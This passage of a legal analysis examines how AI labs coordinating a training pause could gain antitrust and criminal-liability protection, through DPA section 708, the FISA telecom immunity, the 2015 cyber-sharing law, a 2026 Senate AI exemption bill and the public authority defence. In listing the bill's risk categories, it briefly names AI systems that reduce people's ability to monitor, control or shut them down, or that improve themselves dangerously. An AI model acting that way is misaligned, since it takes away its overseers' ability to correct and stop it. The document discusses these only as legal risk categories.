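6. *Monitoring.* Members keep records that officials can inspect, and a federal employee attends every meeting held to carry out the agreement. The Attorney General or the sponsoring official can change or end the agreement at any time. Members then immediately lose protection for any later act that the change no longer allows.
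7. *Expiry.* The agreement ends after five years unless officials renew it with a new certification and a new finding.

Members put an agreement into practice through *plans of action*, documents that set out their methods. Each plan needs the same certification and finding as the agreement.

If an event "degrades or destroys critical infrastructure", the President can excuse the official from the ten-day consultation and publish the rules and meeting notices as soon as practicable. The Attorney General still has to make the finding about less anticompetitive alternatives. This exception would not help labs that wanted to pause before an AI system damaged a power grid.

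### What members must prove

A member that relies on section 708(j) has the burden of proof. To defend its part in a training pause, Alder would have to show that:

- the President initiated the agreement, and officials approved it under section 708;
- the President or a delegated official authorised and actively supervised it;
- the agreement or an approved plan specified what Alder did, or its scope included it; and
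- Alder complied with section 708, the regulations and the agreement's terms.

The defence also covers steps a company takes to develop an agreement before officials approve it, provided the company follows the rules. Alder would therefore be protected if it discussed a pause at an official meeting, but not if it had already settled the terms with other labs at a private dinner.

Alder can prove everything on the list and still lose the defence if Birch shows that Alder acted "for the purpose of violating the antitrust laws". Until 1991, the company had to prove its good faith. Congress deliberately moved the burden to the plaintiff, but it also added the requirement of active supervision, a phrase the Supreme Court had used in *Midcal*.

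The section 708 defence applies in civil and criminal cases, and to injunctions as well as damages, whereas section 707 covers only damages and penalties. The defence also applies to state antitrust laws, so a section 708 agreement would protect the labs in Texas, which Vermont's approval of a pause could not do.

Section 708 provides a defence to liability, so a lab whose defence a judge rejected would probably have to wait for a final judgment to appeal. Section 708 also has no equivalent to section 707's protection for companies that obey an order a court later finds invalid. If officials skipped a required step, a court could rule that they never approved the agreement "in accordance with this section". Alder would then have no defence even for the months before the ruling, so its lawyers should check the government's paperwork before it stops training.

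Section 708(o) gives companies a separate defence to breach-of-contract claims. A company must show that the breach was "caused predominantly" by action it took during an emergency to carry out an approved agreement. Suppose Alder has promised a hospital chain a new model by March, and an approved pause begins in January. Alder could use this defence if the pause was the main reason it missed the deadline, but not if the model was already a year behind schedule. It would also have to limit the hospital chain's losses, perhaps by keeping an older model running. Section 708 doesn't define "emergency", so a pause agreement should identify the emergency it addresses.

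### The nuclear fuel consortium

The most developed recent example concerns nuclear reactor fuel. On May 23, 2025, President Trump ordered the Energy Secretary to seek voluntary agreements with American nuclear companies (Executive Order 14302). The Department of Energy announced a consortium in August and held its first meeting on October 23. It published a draft agreement on November 17 and gave the public one week to comment. The Federal Register (2025) published the Justice Department's approval on December 19, which was 210 days after the executive order.

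Officials then revised the agreement. On April 17, 2026, Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, made the required finding about the new version, according to the department's *Notice Pursuant to the Defense Production Act of 1950* (2026). He made a matching finding about its plans of action, and the department published both findings on April 23.

The consortium has three committees. One covers uranium supply, from mining to enrichment. Another covers making fuel, recycling it and using it in reactors, and the third covers workers, supply chains and finance. Membership is free and open to any US company involved in the fuel cycle, including subsidiaries of foreign companies, but the department must approve each member.

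Members may consult each other about the capacity of the fuel supply chain and carry out the methods in the plans, but they cannot assume that every deal between them is protected. Haynes Boone's *The DOE's Proposed Nuclear Fuel Cycle Consortium*, an analysis of the November draft, tied the antitrust protection to actions under approved plans. Two enrichment companies that wanted to divide customers would need to show that a plan included the division or that it fell within the plan's scope. The April notices would not be enough, because they only name the committees' subjects.

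The Justice Department's press release, *Antitrust Division Approves Department of Energy Defense Production Act Consortium’s Updated Voluntary*, called the protection a "limited antitrust defense" and said the department would lead the monitoring, together with the FTC and the Department of Energy. According to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Energy Security Monitor Vol. 1 No. 7*, the November draft also provided for a steering committee that included both antitrust agencies, and it required members to keep records for five years.

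The Justice Department's published notices repeat the legal test without explaining which less restrictive options officials rejected. That may be enough for a consortium that aims to increase the fuel supply, because its members' customers want more fuel. If labs agreed to produce less, their customers would probably challenge the finding, so the labs would benefit from having detailed reasons on record.

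### Masks and munitions

The government also used section 708 during the pandemic. On March 27, 2020, Trump gave two cabinet secretaries the power to seek agreements. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) then sponsored an agreement with makers and distributors of medical supplies. It took effect on August 17, 143 days later, although FEMA already had rules for such agreements.

Five large medical distributors had started working with FEMA long before August. In April the Justice Department told them in a letter that it did not intend to challenge that work, but the letter did not prevent private plaintiffs from suing.

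The pandemic agreement was more limited than a training pause. The Congressional Research Service describes such agreements as a way to coordinate information-sharing, and they aimed to get scarce supplies to the people who needed them. FEMA later acknowledged that it might not have had enough trained staff to manage its DPA powers. A similar shortage would worry members of a pause agreement, because they cannot use section 708(j) unless officials actively supervise them. If the sponsoring department had only two people who understood AI training, a judge might decide that it had not actively supervised the pause.

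The latest attempt concerns munitions. In a memorandum dated June 11, 2026, Trump found that bottlenecks in weapons production might threaten national defence, and he authorized Defense Secretary Hegseth to seek voluntary agreements (Federal Register, 2026). Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon's head of industrial policy, said it had taken nine months to get that far, according to Defense One's *Defense Business Brief* (2026).

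Roque (2026) reported in *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act* that Cadenazzi said the agreements would let suppliers "essentially collude". But Trump's memorandum completed only the first stage, and it would not have protected two makers of rocket motors if they had begun fixing prices the next day.

No munitions agreement appears to have resulted by early December 2026. A secret one is unlikely, because an agreement cannot take effect until the Attorney General publishes a finding.

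### Can a training pause help provide for the national defence?

Section 708 agreements must "help provide for the national defense". The DPA defines national defense to include military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space, the protection of critical infrastructure, and directly related activities. The definition does not mention AI, but it also does not mention masks, which a Section 708 agreement covered during the COVID-19 pandemic.

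A pause would have been much harder to fit into the law before 2009, because agreements then had to help defend the country through preparedness programmes and "the expansion of productive capacity and supply". Labs would not expand capacity or supply by stopping training. Congress replaced those words with "national defense", although the section's heading still refers to expanding production. Opponents of a pause would cite the heading and the name of the Act, with some justification, but the current text is broader than both.

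The labs' best argument is that a pause would protect critical infrastructure. Suppose tests suggest that the next generation of models could break into power grid control systems, and utilities need 90 days to fix the flaws. A pause for those 90 days would be fairly directly connected to protecting the grid.

The Attorney General would still have to ask whether something less restrictive would work. The labs could finish training their models but delay releasing them, and could give them to the utilities first to help find the flaws. To justify a halt in training, the labs would need evidence that a model is dangerous even if nobody releases it. They might show that foreign spies were likely to steal it, or that the labs could not reliably control it inside their own data centres.

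A pause to give society more time to adapt to AI would be much harder to approve. Officials could call it homeland security, but the Act's definition of that term lists only efforts against terrorism. The definition uses the word "includes", so other efforts might count, but a court would probably want a more specific threat than rapid change.

Officials might also conclude that a pause would harm national defence, because the military wants better models and foreign labs would keep training. Section 708 leaves that judgment initially to the President, and courts are usually reluctant to overrule a President on defence. A judge would be more likely to accept a finding that identified a specific danger and explained why American labs should stop even if others continued.

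Although section 708 is permanent, the Act's definition of national defence will lapse after December 11, 2026, unless Congress acts. Courts would probably still look to the old definition, but a department planning a new kind of agreement might prefer to wait for Congress to renew it.

### Approval may come too late

If act 2 took as long as the pandemic and nuclear agreements, approval would take about five to seven months. In theory, a department that already had suitable rules could move faster. It could complete the ten-day consultation and the seven-day meeting notice in under a month, but it would then have to negotiate the pause, write a plan and persuade the Attorney General in the remaining time. A department without such rules would need longer.

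Suppose officials invite Alder and two other labs to discuss a six-month pause in training, and the labs agree to start it on January 1. The Attorney General approves the agreement on June 1. Section 708(j) would cover their official meetings in the spring, but probably not the halt before June, because it protects carrying out an agreement only after approval. A customer could sue over those five months. Each lab could instead decide by itself to stop while officials worked on the agreement, but the others might continue.

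A better approach would be to approve an agreement in advance. Airlines in the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, which Defense One lists as an existing Pentagon arrangement of this kind, commit in peacetime to supply aircraft if the government calls on them. Labs could similarly agree to all stop training for 90 days if a government test found a specified hacking ability. The Attorney General could then consider the likely harm to competition without time pressure. But officials would have to define the test precisely, because a vague one would leave the labs to decide together when to stop.

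An approved agreement would also solve the problem Felstead identified with private pauses, which is that the labs' checks on each other help prove an illegal agreement. Under section 708, the labs admit they have an agreement, so inspections and shared records would help them show they followed it.

### Companies outside the agreement

Birch does not have to join. Participants must be "reasonably representative" of the industry, but they need not include every company. Birch could keep training and sue the members for anything they did outside the agreement.

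Suppose an approved plan bars members from training runs above 10^26 computing operations for 180 days. The members also do four other things:

- They stop selling chips to Birch, because they are afraid that it will overtake them.
- They agree not to cut the prices of their existing models.
- They promise not to hire each other's researchers.
- They stay paused for another month after the 180 days end.

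The plan mentions none of these. Birch could sue over the chips, customers over the prices, and researchers over lost job offers. The members might argue that the plan covered cutting off Birch because the pause would not have worked otherwise. They would probably lose, since a plan that limits their own training does not authorise them to limit anyone else's. Customers could also sue over the extra month.

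Officials could try to write the chip boycott into the plan. The Attorney General would then have to find that the pause could not reasonably achieve its purpose without the boycott, which would be difficult if the other labs could pause safely while Birch continued. The Attorney General and the FTC also have a duty to protect competition while they monitor the agreement. If they approved the boycott anyway, Alder would have a defence that an official's phone call could not provide.

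Birch might still win by proving an unlawful purpose. Suppose Alder proposes the 10^26 threshold because it knows that Birch plans to join and that Birch's next model, unlike Alder's, will need a run slightly above it. Everyone complies with the plan, but an internal email shows that Alder chose the number to cripple Birch. Alder would argue that wanting to get ahead of a competitor is different from intending to violate antitrust law. This argument may help if Alder also had a genuine safety reason for the threshold. If Alder's engineers had told it that the number was meaningless for safety, it could lose the defence because of the email.

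Under section 708, an approved agreement would give Alder defences to antitrust and contract claims, but not to tort claims or computer crime charges. A member that broke into Birch's systems to find out whether Birch was still training could be prosecuted for hacking, even if the plan called for the break-in.

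## Immunities Congress writes for particular conduct: telephone surveillance, cyber threats and AI

Section 708 protects labs only if the government sponsors and approves their agreement. Congress can also pass a separate law to protect one kind of conduct, either in advance or after lawsuits have begun. It protected the telephone companies that helped with secret surveillance after September 11 only once their customers had sued. It gave companies advance protection for sharing information about cyber threats, and in 2026 two senators proposed the same for AI labs that agree to slow down.

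### A locked room in San Francisco

Soon after September 11, 2001, President Bush authorised the National Security Agency (NSA) to intercept some communications between the United States and other countries without the warrants that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) generally required. Bush later said the programme targeted people linked to al-Qaeda. Private companies carried the calls and emails, so officials wrote to ask them for help.

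*The New York Times* revealed the programme in December 2005. The next month, AT&T customers sued the company in *Hepting v. AT&T*, alleging a far larger operation than Bush had described. Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, gave evidence about a locked room in the company's San Francisco offices and equipment that sent copies of internet traffic there. The federal wiretap statute allows damages of $10,000 per victim, so a class of one million customers could have claimed $10 billion.

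Federal law already gave phone companies a way to get immunity in advance. Customers could not sue over surveillance if the company had a court order, or a written certification from the Attorney General that the law required no warrant and that all statutory requirements had been met. AT&T would not say whether it had a certification, because the government regarded the answer as a state secret.

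In July 2006 Judge Vaughn Walker let the case proceed. He rejected the argument that its whole subject was secret, because officials had publicly confirmed the programme and AT&T had acknowledged helping the government when lawfully asked. If there was a certification, he could examine it in private. The customers had alleged that AT&T acted without lawful authorisation, which was enough at that stage.

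AT&T also claimed qualified immunity, which protects officials who make reasonable mistakes about the law. Walker held that no reasonable company could have thought the alleged mass surveillance was legal. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1972 that the government needed warrants for domestic security wiretaps.

### The certificate that ended the cases

AT&T and the government appealed, but Congress acted before the appeals court ruled. The FISA Amendments Act of July 2008 told judges to dismiss a suit over help given to an intelligence agency if the Attorney General filed a certificate with the court. The certificate could state that the company had acted under a court order or another recognised legal process, or that it had not helped at all. Congress added one more option for the programme that began in 2001. The Attorney General could certify that:

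- the President had authorised the activity between September 11, 2001 and January 17, 2007;
- its purpose was to detect or prevent a terrorist attack on the United States; and
- the Attorney General, or the head or deputy head of an intelligence agency, had sent the company a written request or directive indicating that the President had authorised the activity and that it had been determined to be lawful.

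A company could receive immunity even if the surveillance was unlawful, as long as it had a letter indicating that someone had decided it was lawful. Congress did not specify who had to make that decision. According to a Senate Intelligence Committee report, the letters normally cited the Attorney General's view, but one, covering less than 60 days, cited the view of the White House Counsel. In March 2004 the acting Attorney General, James Comey, had refused to approve the programme.

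Judges had to accept the certificate if "substantial evidence" supported it, a lenient standard, and they could review the evidence in secret. Customers might never learn whether their phone company had received a letter or had done nothing.

Attorney General Michael Mukasey filed his certificate in September 2008, and Walker dismissed the cases the following June. In *In re NSA Telecommunications Records Litigation* (2011), the Ninth Circuit upheld the law. The customers argued that Congress had handed the Attorney General its own power to decide who was exempt from the surveillance statutes, but the court found that Congress had set the conditions and given him enough guidance on when to use them. The court also rejected the argument that Congress had unconstitutionally taken away their lawsuits, reasoning that a pending claim does not become a vested right until final judgment and that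 a judge had still reviewed the evidence.

The Ninth Circuit noted that customers could still sue the government. Some did, in *Jewel v. NSA*, and lost on appeal in 2021 without a ruling on whether the surveillance was lawful.

### Acting first and hoping for a rescue

A lab might look at AT&T and conclude that Congress will look after companies that help in a crisis. That would be a mistake.

Congress nearly left the phone companies without immunity for their past assistance. A temporary law in August 2007 protected only future assistance. Bush demanded protection for past assistance too, and the Senate agreed in February 2008, but the House let the temporary law lapse rather than accept that protection. In March the House passed a bill without the immunity, and the two chambers did not compromise until the summer. The phone companies had unusual bargaining power because the government needed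 their networks for future surveillance. Far fewer members of Congress would want to defend Alder if it had wiped Birch's servers at an official's request.

Alder would also have to guess what conditions Congress might set. A phone company that had helped after an unrecorded phone call would have failed the 2008 test, which required a written request from a sufficiently senior official. A company with such a request still needed the Attorney General to file the certificate, which the law did not require him to do. The administration that had asked for the help was still in office in September 2008, but a suit over something Alder did in 2026 could easily last until 2029, when another president's Attorney General would decide whether to help.

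In *Plaut v. Spendthrift Farm* (1995), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot make courts reopen final judgments. The phone companies' cases were still pending when the law passed, so that limit did not apply. But if Birch wins and Alder runs out of appeals before Congress acts, Alder will have to pay.

By contrast, the phone company Qwest refused to hand over customers' call records because officials offered no legal process, according to a lawyer for its former chief executive. A company that refuses does not need immunity, although it may lose the government's business.

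### Sharing information about cyber threats

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects conduct in advance. Private companies do not violate antitrust law by exchanging *cyber threat indicators* (such as the address of a server that hackers are using) or *defensive measures* (such as software that blocks the hackers), or by helping each other prevent, investigate or limit an attack. They don't have to notify anyone or get approval.

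Congress kept the protection narrow. The Act does not permit price-fixing, dividing markets, monopolising, boycotts, or exchanging customer lists or plans for future competition. If Alder learns that hackers are stealing models through a flaw in a popular cloud service, it can warn Birch and five other labs the same day, but Alder and the other five cannot use the warning as an excuse to agree not to sell to Birch.

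The Act also would not protect act 4, the disruption of Birch's systems. A company may operate a defensive measure on its own systems, or on someone else's with written consent. The definition of a defensive measure excludes anything that destroys or substantially harms another company's system without that consent.

This protection is also temporary. It lapsed on September 30, 2025, and Congress revived it in November. In early 2026, Congress extended it to September 30, 2026. Companies will be protected for what they share after that date only if there is another extension, like the DPA's extension to December 11. They remain protected for what they shared before a lapse.

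### The 2026 AI bill

Senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, used the 2015 clause as a model for AI. Their Senate bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, would create two antitrust exemptions. One would let companies exchange information and assistance about certain AI risks. The other goes well beyond the 2015 Act, because it would let companies agree to delay or limit the release, use, development or training of AI. This second exemption comes closer than anything else in these statutes to directly addressing act 2, in which Alder and other labs agree to stop training new models.

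The bill lists six risks, any of which is enough. They are the potential for an AI system to:

- be stolen, copied, weaponised or developed by a "covered nation" (China, Russia, Iran or North Korea) in a way that significantly threatens national security;
- substantially help someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon;
- disrupt critical infrastructure, with a significant effect on security or on public health or safety;
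- substantially reduce people's ability to monitor, control or shut it down;
- improve itself, or other AI, in a way that creates a substantial risk of one of the harms above; or
- be vulnerable to unauthorised access that creates such a risk or benefits a covered nation.

These categories are broad. Almost any new frontier model could help hackers to some degree, so labs would rarely struggle to name a covered risk. But the list leaves out job losses, misinformation and the general worry that society needs more time to adapt, so labs that paused for those reasons would get no protection.

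#### What the labs would have to prove

The exemption would be an *affirmative defence*, so Alder would have to prove that it acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing covered risks. It would have to show that this was more likely than not, which is the ordinary civil standard. An "insubstantial part" of the action may still have another purpose.

This test could cause trouble because labs always have commercial purposes. Suppose Alder's safety team wants a 90-day pause because the next model may be able to break into power grids, and its finance team supports the pause because it will save $300 million in computing costs. Alder could argue that the saving was a side effect and that it would have paused anyway. A customer's lawyer would cite the finance team's emails and argue that $300 million is not insubstantial. A jury might have to settle the dispute years after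 the pause ended. The exemption would therefore not give Alder immunity from suit, and Alder would have to hand over the emails to use it.

A successful defence would still be valuable because the bill's definition of antitrust law includes state antitrust statutes that are consistent with federal law. The defence would therefore avoid much of the problem facing a pause authorised by a single state. The bill also has no expiry date.

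#### Notice is not direction

Before they begin a coordinated pause, the labs would have to send written notice to the Assistant Attorney General who runs the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They could then begin the pause without waiting for a reply.

This is very different from acting at the government's request or direction. The labs would decide whether to pause, for how long and on what terms, and the department's silence would not mean it approved. They could be protected even if the President publicly opposed the pause.

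A government request would not satisfy the bill's conditions. Suppose a Commerce Department official phones Alder and two other labs and asks them to stop training for 90 days. The labs would still have to notify the Antitrust Division first and prove their purpose. If they agreed mainly to keep their federal contracts, they would fail the exclusive-purpose test. The official's warning might help show that the labs took a risk seriously, but only if it identified one of the six risks.

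#### Injunctions

The Attorney General could ask a court to stop a pause that violates antitrust law. The exemption would not prevent an injunction if the labs failed to prove their purpose, or if the Attorney General showed that the pause was reasonably likely to increase covered risks overall.

An administration that opposed a pause could argue that if three American labs stopped for six months, a Chinese developer might take the lead, which could increase the risk that a covered nation would build a dangerous system. If the Attorney General persuaded a judge of this, Alder would have to resume competing, but it could still use the exemption against customers who sued for damages over the months before the injunction. Customers could not make the argument about increased risk themselves.

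A House amendment drafted in June by Representative Bob Latta of Ohio would give officials more power. The labs would have to notify the FTC as well as the Attorney General, and would lose the exemption if either determined that they were acting in bad faith or "otherwise unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". A lab could therefore comply with every condition and still lose the exemption because an official disagreed about what was reasonable.

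Latta's wording has another weakness. The Senate bill covers labs that "enter into agreements" to limit AI, while his amendment covers exchanging information or assistance to coordinate strategies for limiting it. A customer could argue that the amendment would let the labs discuss a pause but not bind themselves to one.

#### A lab that has not agreed

Birch might refuse to pause, and the others might want to stop it. The Senate bill is surprisingly unclear about whether they could.

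It would exempt agreements to limit "the release, deployment, use, development, training" of AI, without specifying that labs may limit only their own AI. Its ban on boycotts applies only to the exemption for sharing information. Alder could argue that Congress deliberately left that ban out of the rules for coordinated delays. On that reading, Alder and two chip sellers could notify the Justice Department, cut off Birch's supply of chips and describe this as limiting the training of a dangerous model.

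Birch has the better argument. The lack of a ban on boycotts has an innocent explanation, because a joint refusal to release a model to customers could itself look like a boycott, and a ban might have cancelled the exemption. Courts also read antitrust exemptions narrowly, as the Supreme Court did with one for insurers in *Group Life & Health v. Royal Drug* (1979). Three competitors that cripple a fourth would also struggle to prove that gaining customers was an insubstantial part of their purpose.

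A narrower restriction would have a better chance of immunity. Suppose the labs discover that Chinese intelligence is using Birch's accounts to copy their models, and they agree to suspend those accounts until Birch fixes its security. They are limiting the use of their own models to deal with a listed risk, and the restriction ends when the risk does. Cutting off Birch's chips would go much further, because Birch needs them for everything it trains. Congress could settle this by stating that each participant may restrict only its own models and services.

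The bill would not protect Alder from claims over acts 3 and 4, because it does not cover broken contracts or damaged computers. It also would not apply if Alder alone refused to supply Birch, because the exemption requires at least two participants.

### The lawsuit over "pacing the frontier"

On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. Their case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, makes a single claim, under section 1 of the Sherman Act. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) describes an alleged conspiracy that took place largely in public.

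On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay urging the leading labs to coordinate limits on AI progress. Within about an hour, according to the complaint, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI endorsed the proposal and committed OpenAI to the first step, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called it the right path. The complaint also alleges that representatives of the companies had been meeting privately and regularly since July, when executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

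Some precedent supports the plaintiffs. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a Texas cinema chain sent eight film distributors a letter that named all of them as recipients and asked them to restrict cheap screenings. The Supreme Court held that competitors can form a conspiracy without signing anything or meeting in secret, if they knowingly accept an invitation to take part in a common plan.

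The labs can answer that praising an essay is not a promise to train more slowly. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a complaint must contain facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, so similar behaviour by competitors is not enough. The *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine also generally protects asking the government for regulation. The plaintiffs have tried to avoid that problem by not objecting to the companies lobbying for regulation or for an antitrust exemption, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Altman's commitment to a first step is more dangerous for the defendants than the praise, and the alleged working group could be worse still, depending on what its members discussed.

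Damages are another difficulty. Nobody's subscription price went up. The plaintiffs claim a "quality-adjusted overcharge", meaning that they paid the same price for a product that improved more slowly. Suppose ten million subscribers each pay $20 a month for a service that is worth $2 a month less because of an agreement. After a year, their trebled damages would be:

$$3 \times 10\text{ million} \times \$2 \times 12 = \$720\text{ million}$$

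To prove the $2, the plaintiffs would have to estimate how good a model would have been if the labs had competed harder. They also concede, according to Levine, that any slowdown had not yet affected the products on sale when they sued. That makes their request for an injunction more promising than their claim for past damages.

The court had not certified a class by early October, and the companies had not responded to the complaint. Their responses were due on October 14 and 15. The first case conference is scheduled for December 23.

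No official ordered or requested the alleged agreement, so the defences for companies that follow government directions give the labs little protection. The Senate bill would not help them much either, because it does not apply to past agreements and requires notice before a pause begins.

### The fight over the exemption

Schiff and Banks tried to attach an exemption to the annual defence policy bill. The Congressional Record shows that they submitted an amendment, apparently this one, on July 13. The Senate ordered it "to lie on the table", which meant it was not adopted but could be considered later. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence legislation earlier in the year. That exemption does not appear to have become law by early December. The Senate bill will expire with the current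 Congress in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

Tim Schnabel and Dan Crane argued in Just Security that the bill would stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security risks. The argument depends on legal uncertainty, since a lab that is 90% sure a joint precaution is legal may still avoid it if being wrong means treble damages. Congress accepted a similar argument about cyber threats in 2015. Amodei made a more modest request in his September essay, asking the government, as Fortune reported, to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". An agreement to stop training goes well beyond a conversation, so people who support Amodei's request could reasonably oppose the bill.

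The Trump administration is hostile to a slowdown. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. The "moat-digging" objection is that an exemption would protect these companies from competitors. It is weaker against a simple pause, because a lab that stops training lets others catch up. It is stronger if the largest labs also agree on expensive safety tests that smaller competitors can't afford, or decide which models are too dangerous for anyone to release. The unclear treatment of companies like Birch also strengthens the objection.

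FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions to agree on limits themselves, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The two requests are compatible, since a lab might prefer a law that binds everyone, expect Congress not to pass one, and want a private agreement in the meantime. But Ferguson's doubt matters in practice because the exemption depends on the labs' good faith. Under Latta's version, the FTC could take the exemption away by finding bad faith.

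In Congress, Republican Senator Josh Hawley also objected, saying there was "no world" in which he would agree to exempt such powerful companies from antitrust law, the Associated Press reported. He feared that they would collude and stifle competition.

Some people think the labs can do useful work under existing law. Altman wrote that OpenAI did not believe it had to wait for an exemption or new legislation to start providing confidence in its safety. This is a good argument for many kinds of cooperation. Labs can usually share the results of dangerous-capability tests without restricting anyone's output. If they set up a joint research project and notify the Justice Department and the FTC, a 1984 statute can limit damages to the actual loss instead of triple that amount. Each lab may also slow down on its own.

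The argument is much weaker for a binding pause. The 1984 statute protects joint research, and an agreement *not* to do research is nearly the opposite. A lab that wants firm promises from its competitors has a real legal problem, and the bill would address it. It is less clear whether Congress should solve the problem this way. Requiring an independent official to approve each pause would answer some of the objections about self-interest, but it would also let a hostile administration block any pause.

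### Paying the victims instead

Immunity leaves injured people to bear their own losses. Congress has two established alternatives for companies that take risks for the government.

Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, lets the President authorise agencies involved in national defence to make contract promises that other laws would forbid. Agencies use it to indemnify contractors against "unusually hazardous or nuclear" risks that insurance does not cover. The standard contract clause covers third-party claims for death, injury, and damage to or loss of use of property, plus reasonable legal costs. In 1998 the Army used this power to protect the maker of the anthrax vaccine given to troops.

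A contractor has to get the promise in writing, as *Hercules* showed, in a contract that defines the risk. Officials generally cannot make such a promise on their own authority, because the Antideficiency Act bars them from making open-ended commitments to spend money that Congress has not provided.

The SAFETY Act of 2002 limits liability instead. It covers anti-terrorism technology that the Department of Homeland Security has approved, and it applies to claims arising from an act of terrorism. There are two levels of protection:

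- *Designation* caps the seller's liability at the amount of insurance that the department requires it to carry, and rules out punitive damages.
- *Certification* adds a presumption that the government contractor defence applies. A plaintiff can defeat the presumption only by showing that the seller committed fraud or wilful misconduct when it gave the department information.

The limits of the SAFETY Act remain largely untested. After a gunman killed 58 people at a Las Vegas concert in 2017, the hotel owner MGM Resorts sued more than 1,000 victims. It asked courts to declare that it was not liable because its security contractor had a SAFETY Act certification. MGM settled with the victims for up to $800 million before any court decided the question.

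Suppose Alder sells an AI system that protects power stations from hackers. Terrorists get past it and cause a blackout that does $500 million of damage, for which Alder would ordinarily be liable. Alder has $100 million of insurance, the amount the department required. With a SAFETY Act designation, the victims could recover at most $100 million from Alder. With an indemnity under Public Law 85-804 and no cap, they could recover the full $500 million, and the government would pay the $400 million that insurance did not cover. With complete immunity, they would get nothing from Alder.

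Indemnity is usually the fairest of the three when officials ask a company to take a risk, because the government that wanted the work pays for the harm. Paying also gives officials a reason to ask whether the work is worth the cost. Alder would still have to defend the lawsuit, but losing would not bankrupt it.

Neither law would protect Alder much if it acted against Birch. The standard indemnity clause might cover the losses of a hospital whose servers Alder's system disabled by mistake during a Defense Department operation, if the contract listed that risk. It does not cover the profits Birch lost because Alder and other labs refused to sell it chips. The SAFETY Act would not apply to that refusal, since Birch's loss would be unrelated to terrorism.

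## Criminal charges and cross-border suits: when a government's orders are a defence

An indemnity can cover what Alder has to pay Birch, but it does not stop a prosecutor from charging the engineers who damaged Birch's computers, a crime that can carry up to ten years in prison. Prosecutors usually have five years to bring charges, so people who acted for one administration could face trial under the next. American criminal law has some defences for people who acted for the government, but they mostly depend on whether the official had the power to authorise the act. Courts in other countries don't have to accept these defences.

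### A burglary for the White House

In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and the White House set up a unit to investigate leaks. Ellsberg's psychiatrist, Lewis Fielding, refused to talk to the FBI, so the unit planned to secretly copy Ellsberg's medical file. John Ehrlichman, the presidential aide who supervised the unit, approved a "covert operation" on condition that it was "not traceable back to the White House". At his trial he testified that he had not known this meant a break-in, but the jury did not believe him.

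E. Howard Hunt, a former CIA officer in the unit, recruited Bernard Barker, who had worked under him during the Bay of Pigs invasion. Hunt told Barker that he worked for an organisation with more authority than the FBI and the CIA, and that the target was a traitor passing secrets to the Soviet embassy. Barker brought in Eugenio Martinez, whom the CIA was still paying a retainer. On September 3 they and a third man broke into Fielding's office, found no file on Ellsberg, and scattered pills to make the break-in look like a drug burglary.

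A jury convicted Ehrlichman, Barker and Martinez of conspiring to violate Fielding's constitutional rights. The federal appeals court in Washington decided their appeals on the same day in May 1976, with opposite results.

In *United States v. Ehrlichman*, the D.C. Circuit rejected Ehrlichman's argument that the President could order searches without a warrant for national security, and had delegated that power to him by telling him to stop the leaks. The court did not decide whether the President had such a power over physical searches. It held that even if he did, he or the Attorney General had to approve the particular search, and nobody claimed that either had. The court reasoned that an aide whom the President asks to look into a problem does not acquire all the President's powers over it.

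Barker and Martinez won a new trial in the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Barker* (1976). Two of the three judges held, for different reasons, that the jury should have considered whether the men had reasonably relied on Hunt. Judge Wilkey would have accepted a defence of *apparent authority* if the facts made it reasonable to trust Hunt and there was a plausible legal theory under which he could have had the power. Judge Merhige asked whether the men had reasonably relied on a view of the law from an official responsible for that area.

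### Real and apparent authority

Most courts have since rejected Wilkey's version. The *public authority defence* now generally requires actual authority: an official with the legal power to authorise the crime must have done so. *The President Told Me To* (Emmerich, 2025) lists six federal appeals courts that take this view. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, leaned towards accepting apparent authority in a 2006 case about a drug informant, but backed away from it in a non-binding decision in 2015, so a Californian lab would be unwise to rely on the 2006 case.

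Two drug cases show how the rule works. In *Rosenthal* (1986), cocaine smugglers said that a CIA agent had approved their work as an intelligence operation. The defence failed because the CIA has no power to authorise drug crimes, whatever the agent said. In *Alvarado* (2015), nobody disputed that Drug Enforcement Administration agents had the power to let an informant join a drug conspiracy. Alvarado lost because he had stopped reporting to the agents and had no evidence that they had approved his part in this conspiracy. The court added that an informant need not get permission for each act.

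An official cannot authorise a crime without legal power to do so, because Congress decides what is criminal and officials have only the powers that the law gives them. Otherwise, a Commerce Department official could suspend the computer-crime laws for Alder with a phone call. Wilkey's best argument for a more lenient rule was that officials know much more than private citizens about what the government may lawfully do. That was a fair point about Barker and Martinez, who were used to taking secret orders without paperwork, but it is a weak one for a company that can quickly ask a dozen lawyers about the order.

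A defendant must also give advance notice of the defence under Federal Rule of Criminal Procedure 12.3, naming the agency, the official and the dates. *Public Authority Defense*, an archived Justice Department guide for prosecutors, says it is not enough that the government knew about a crime and did nothing, and warns that such a rule would create "a haven for the paranoid felon". Alder would therefore have no defence if the FBI watched it attack Birch's servers and stayed silent.

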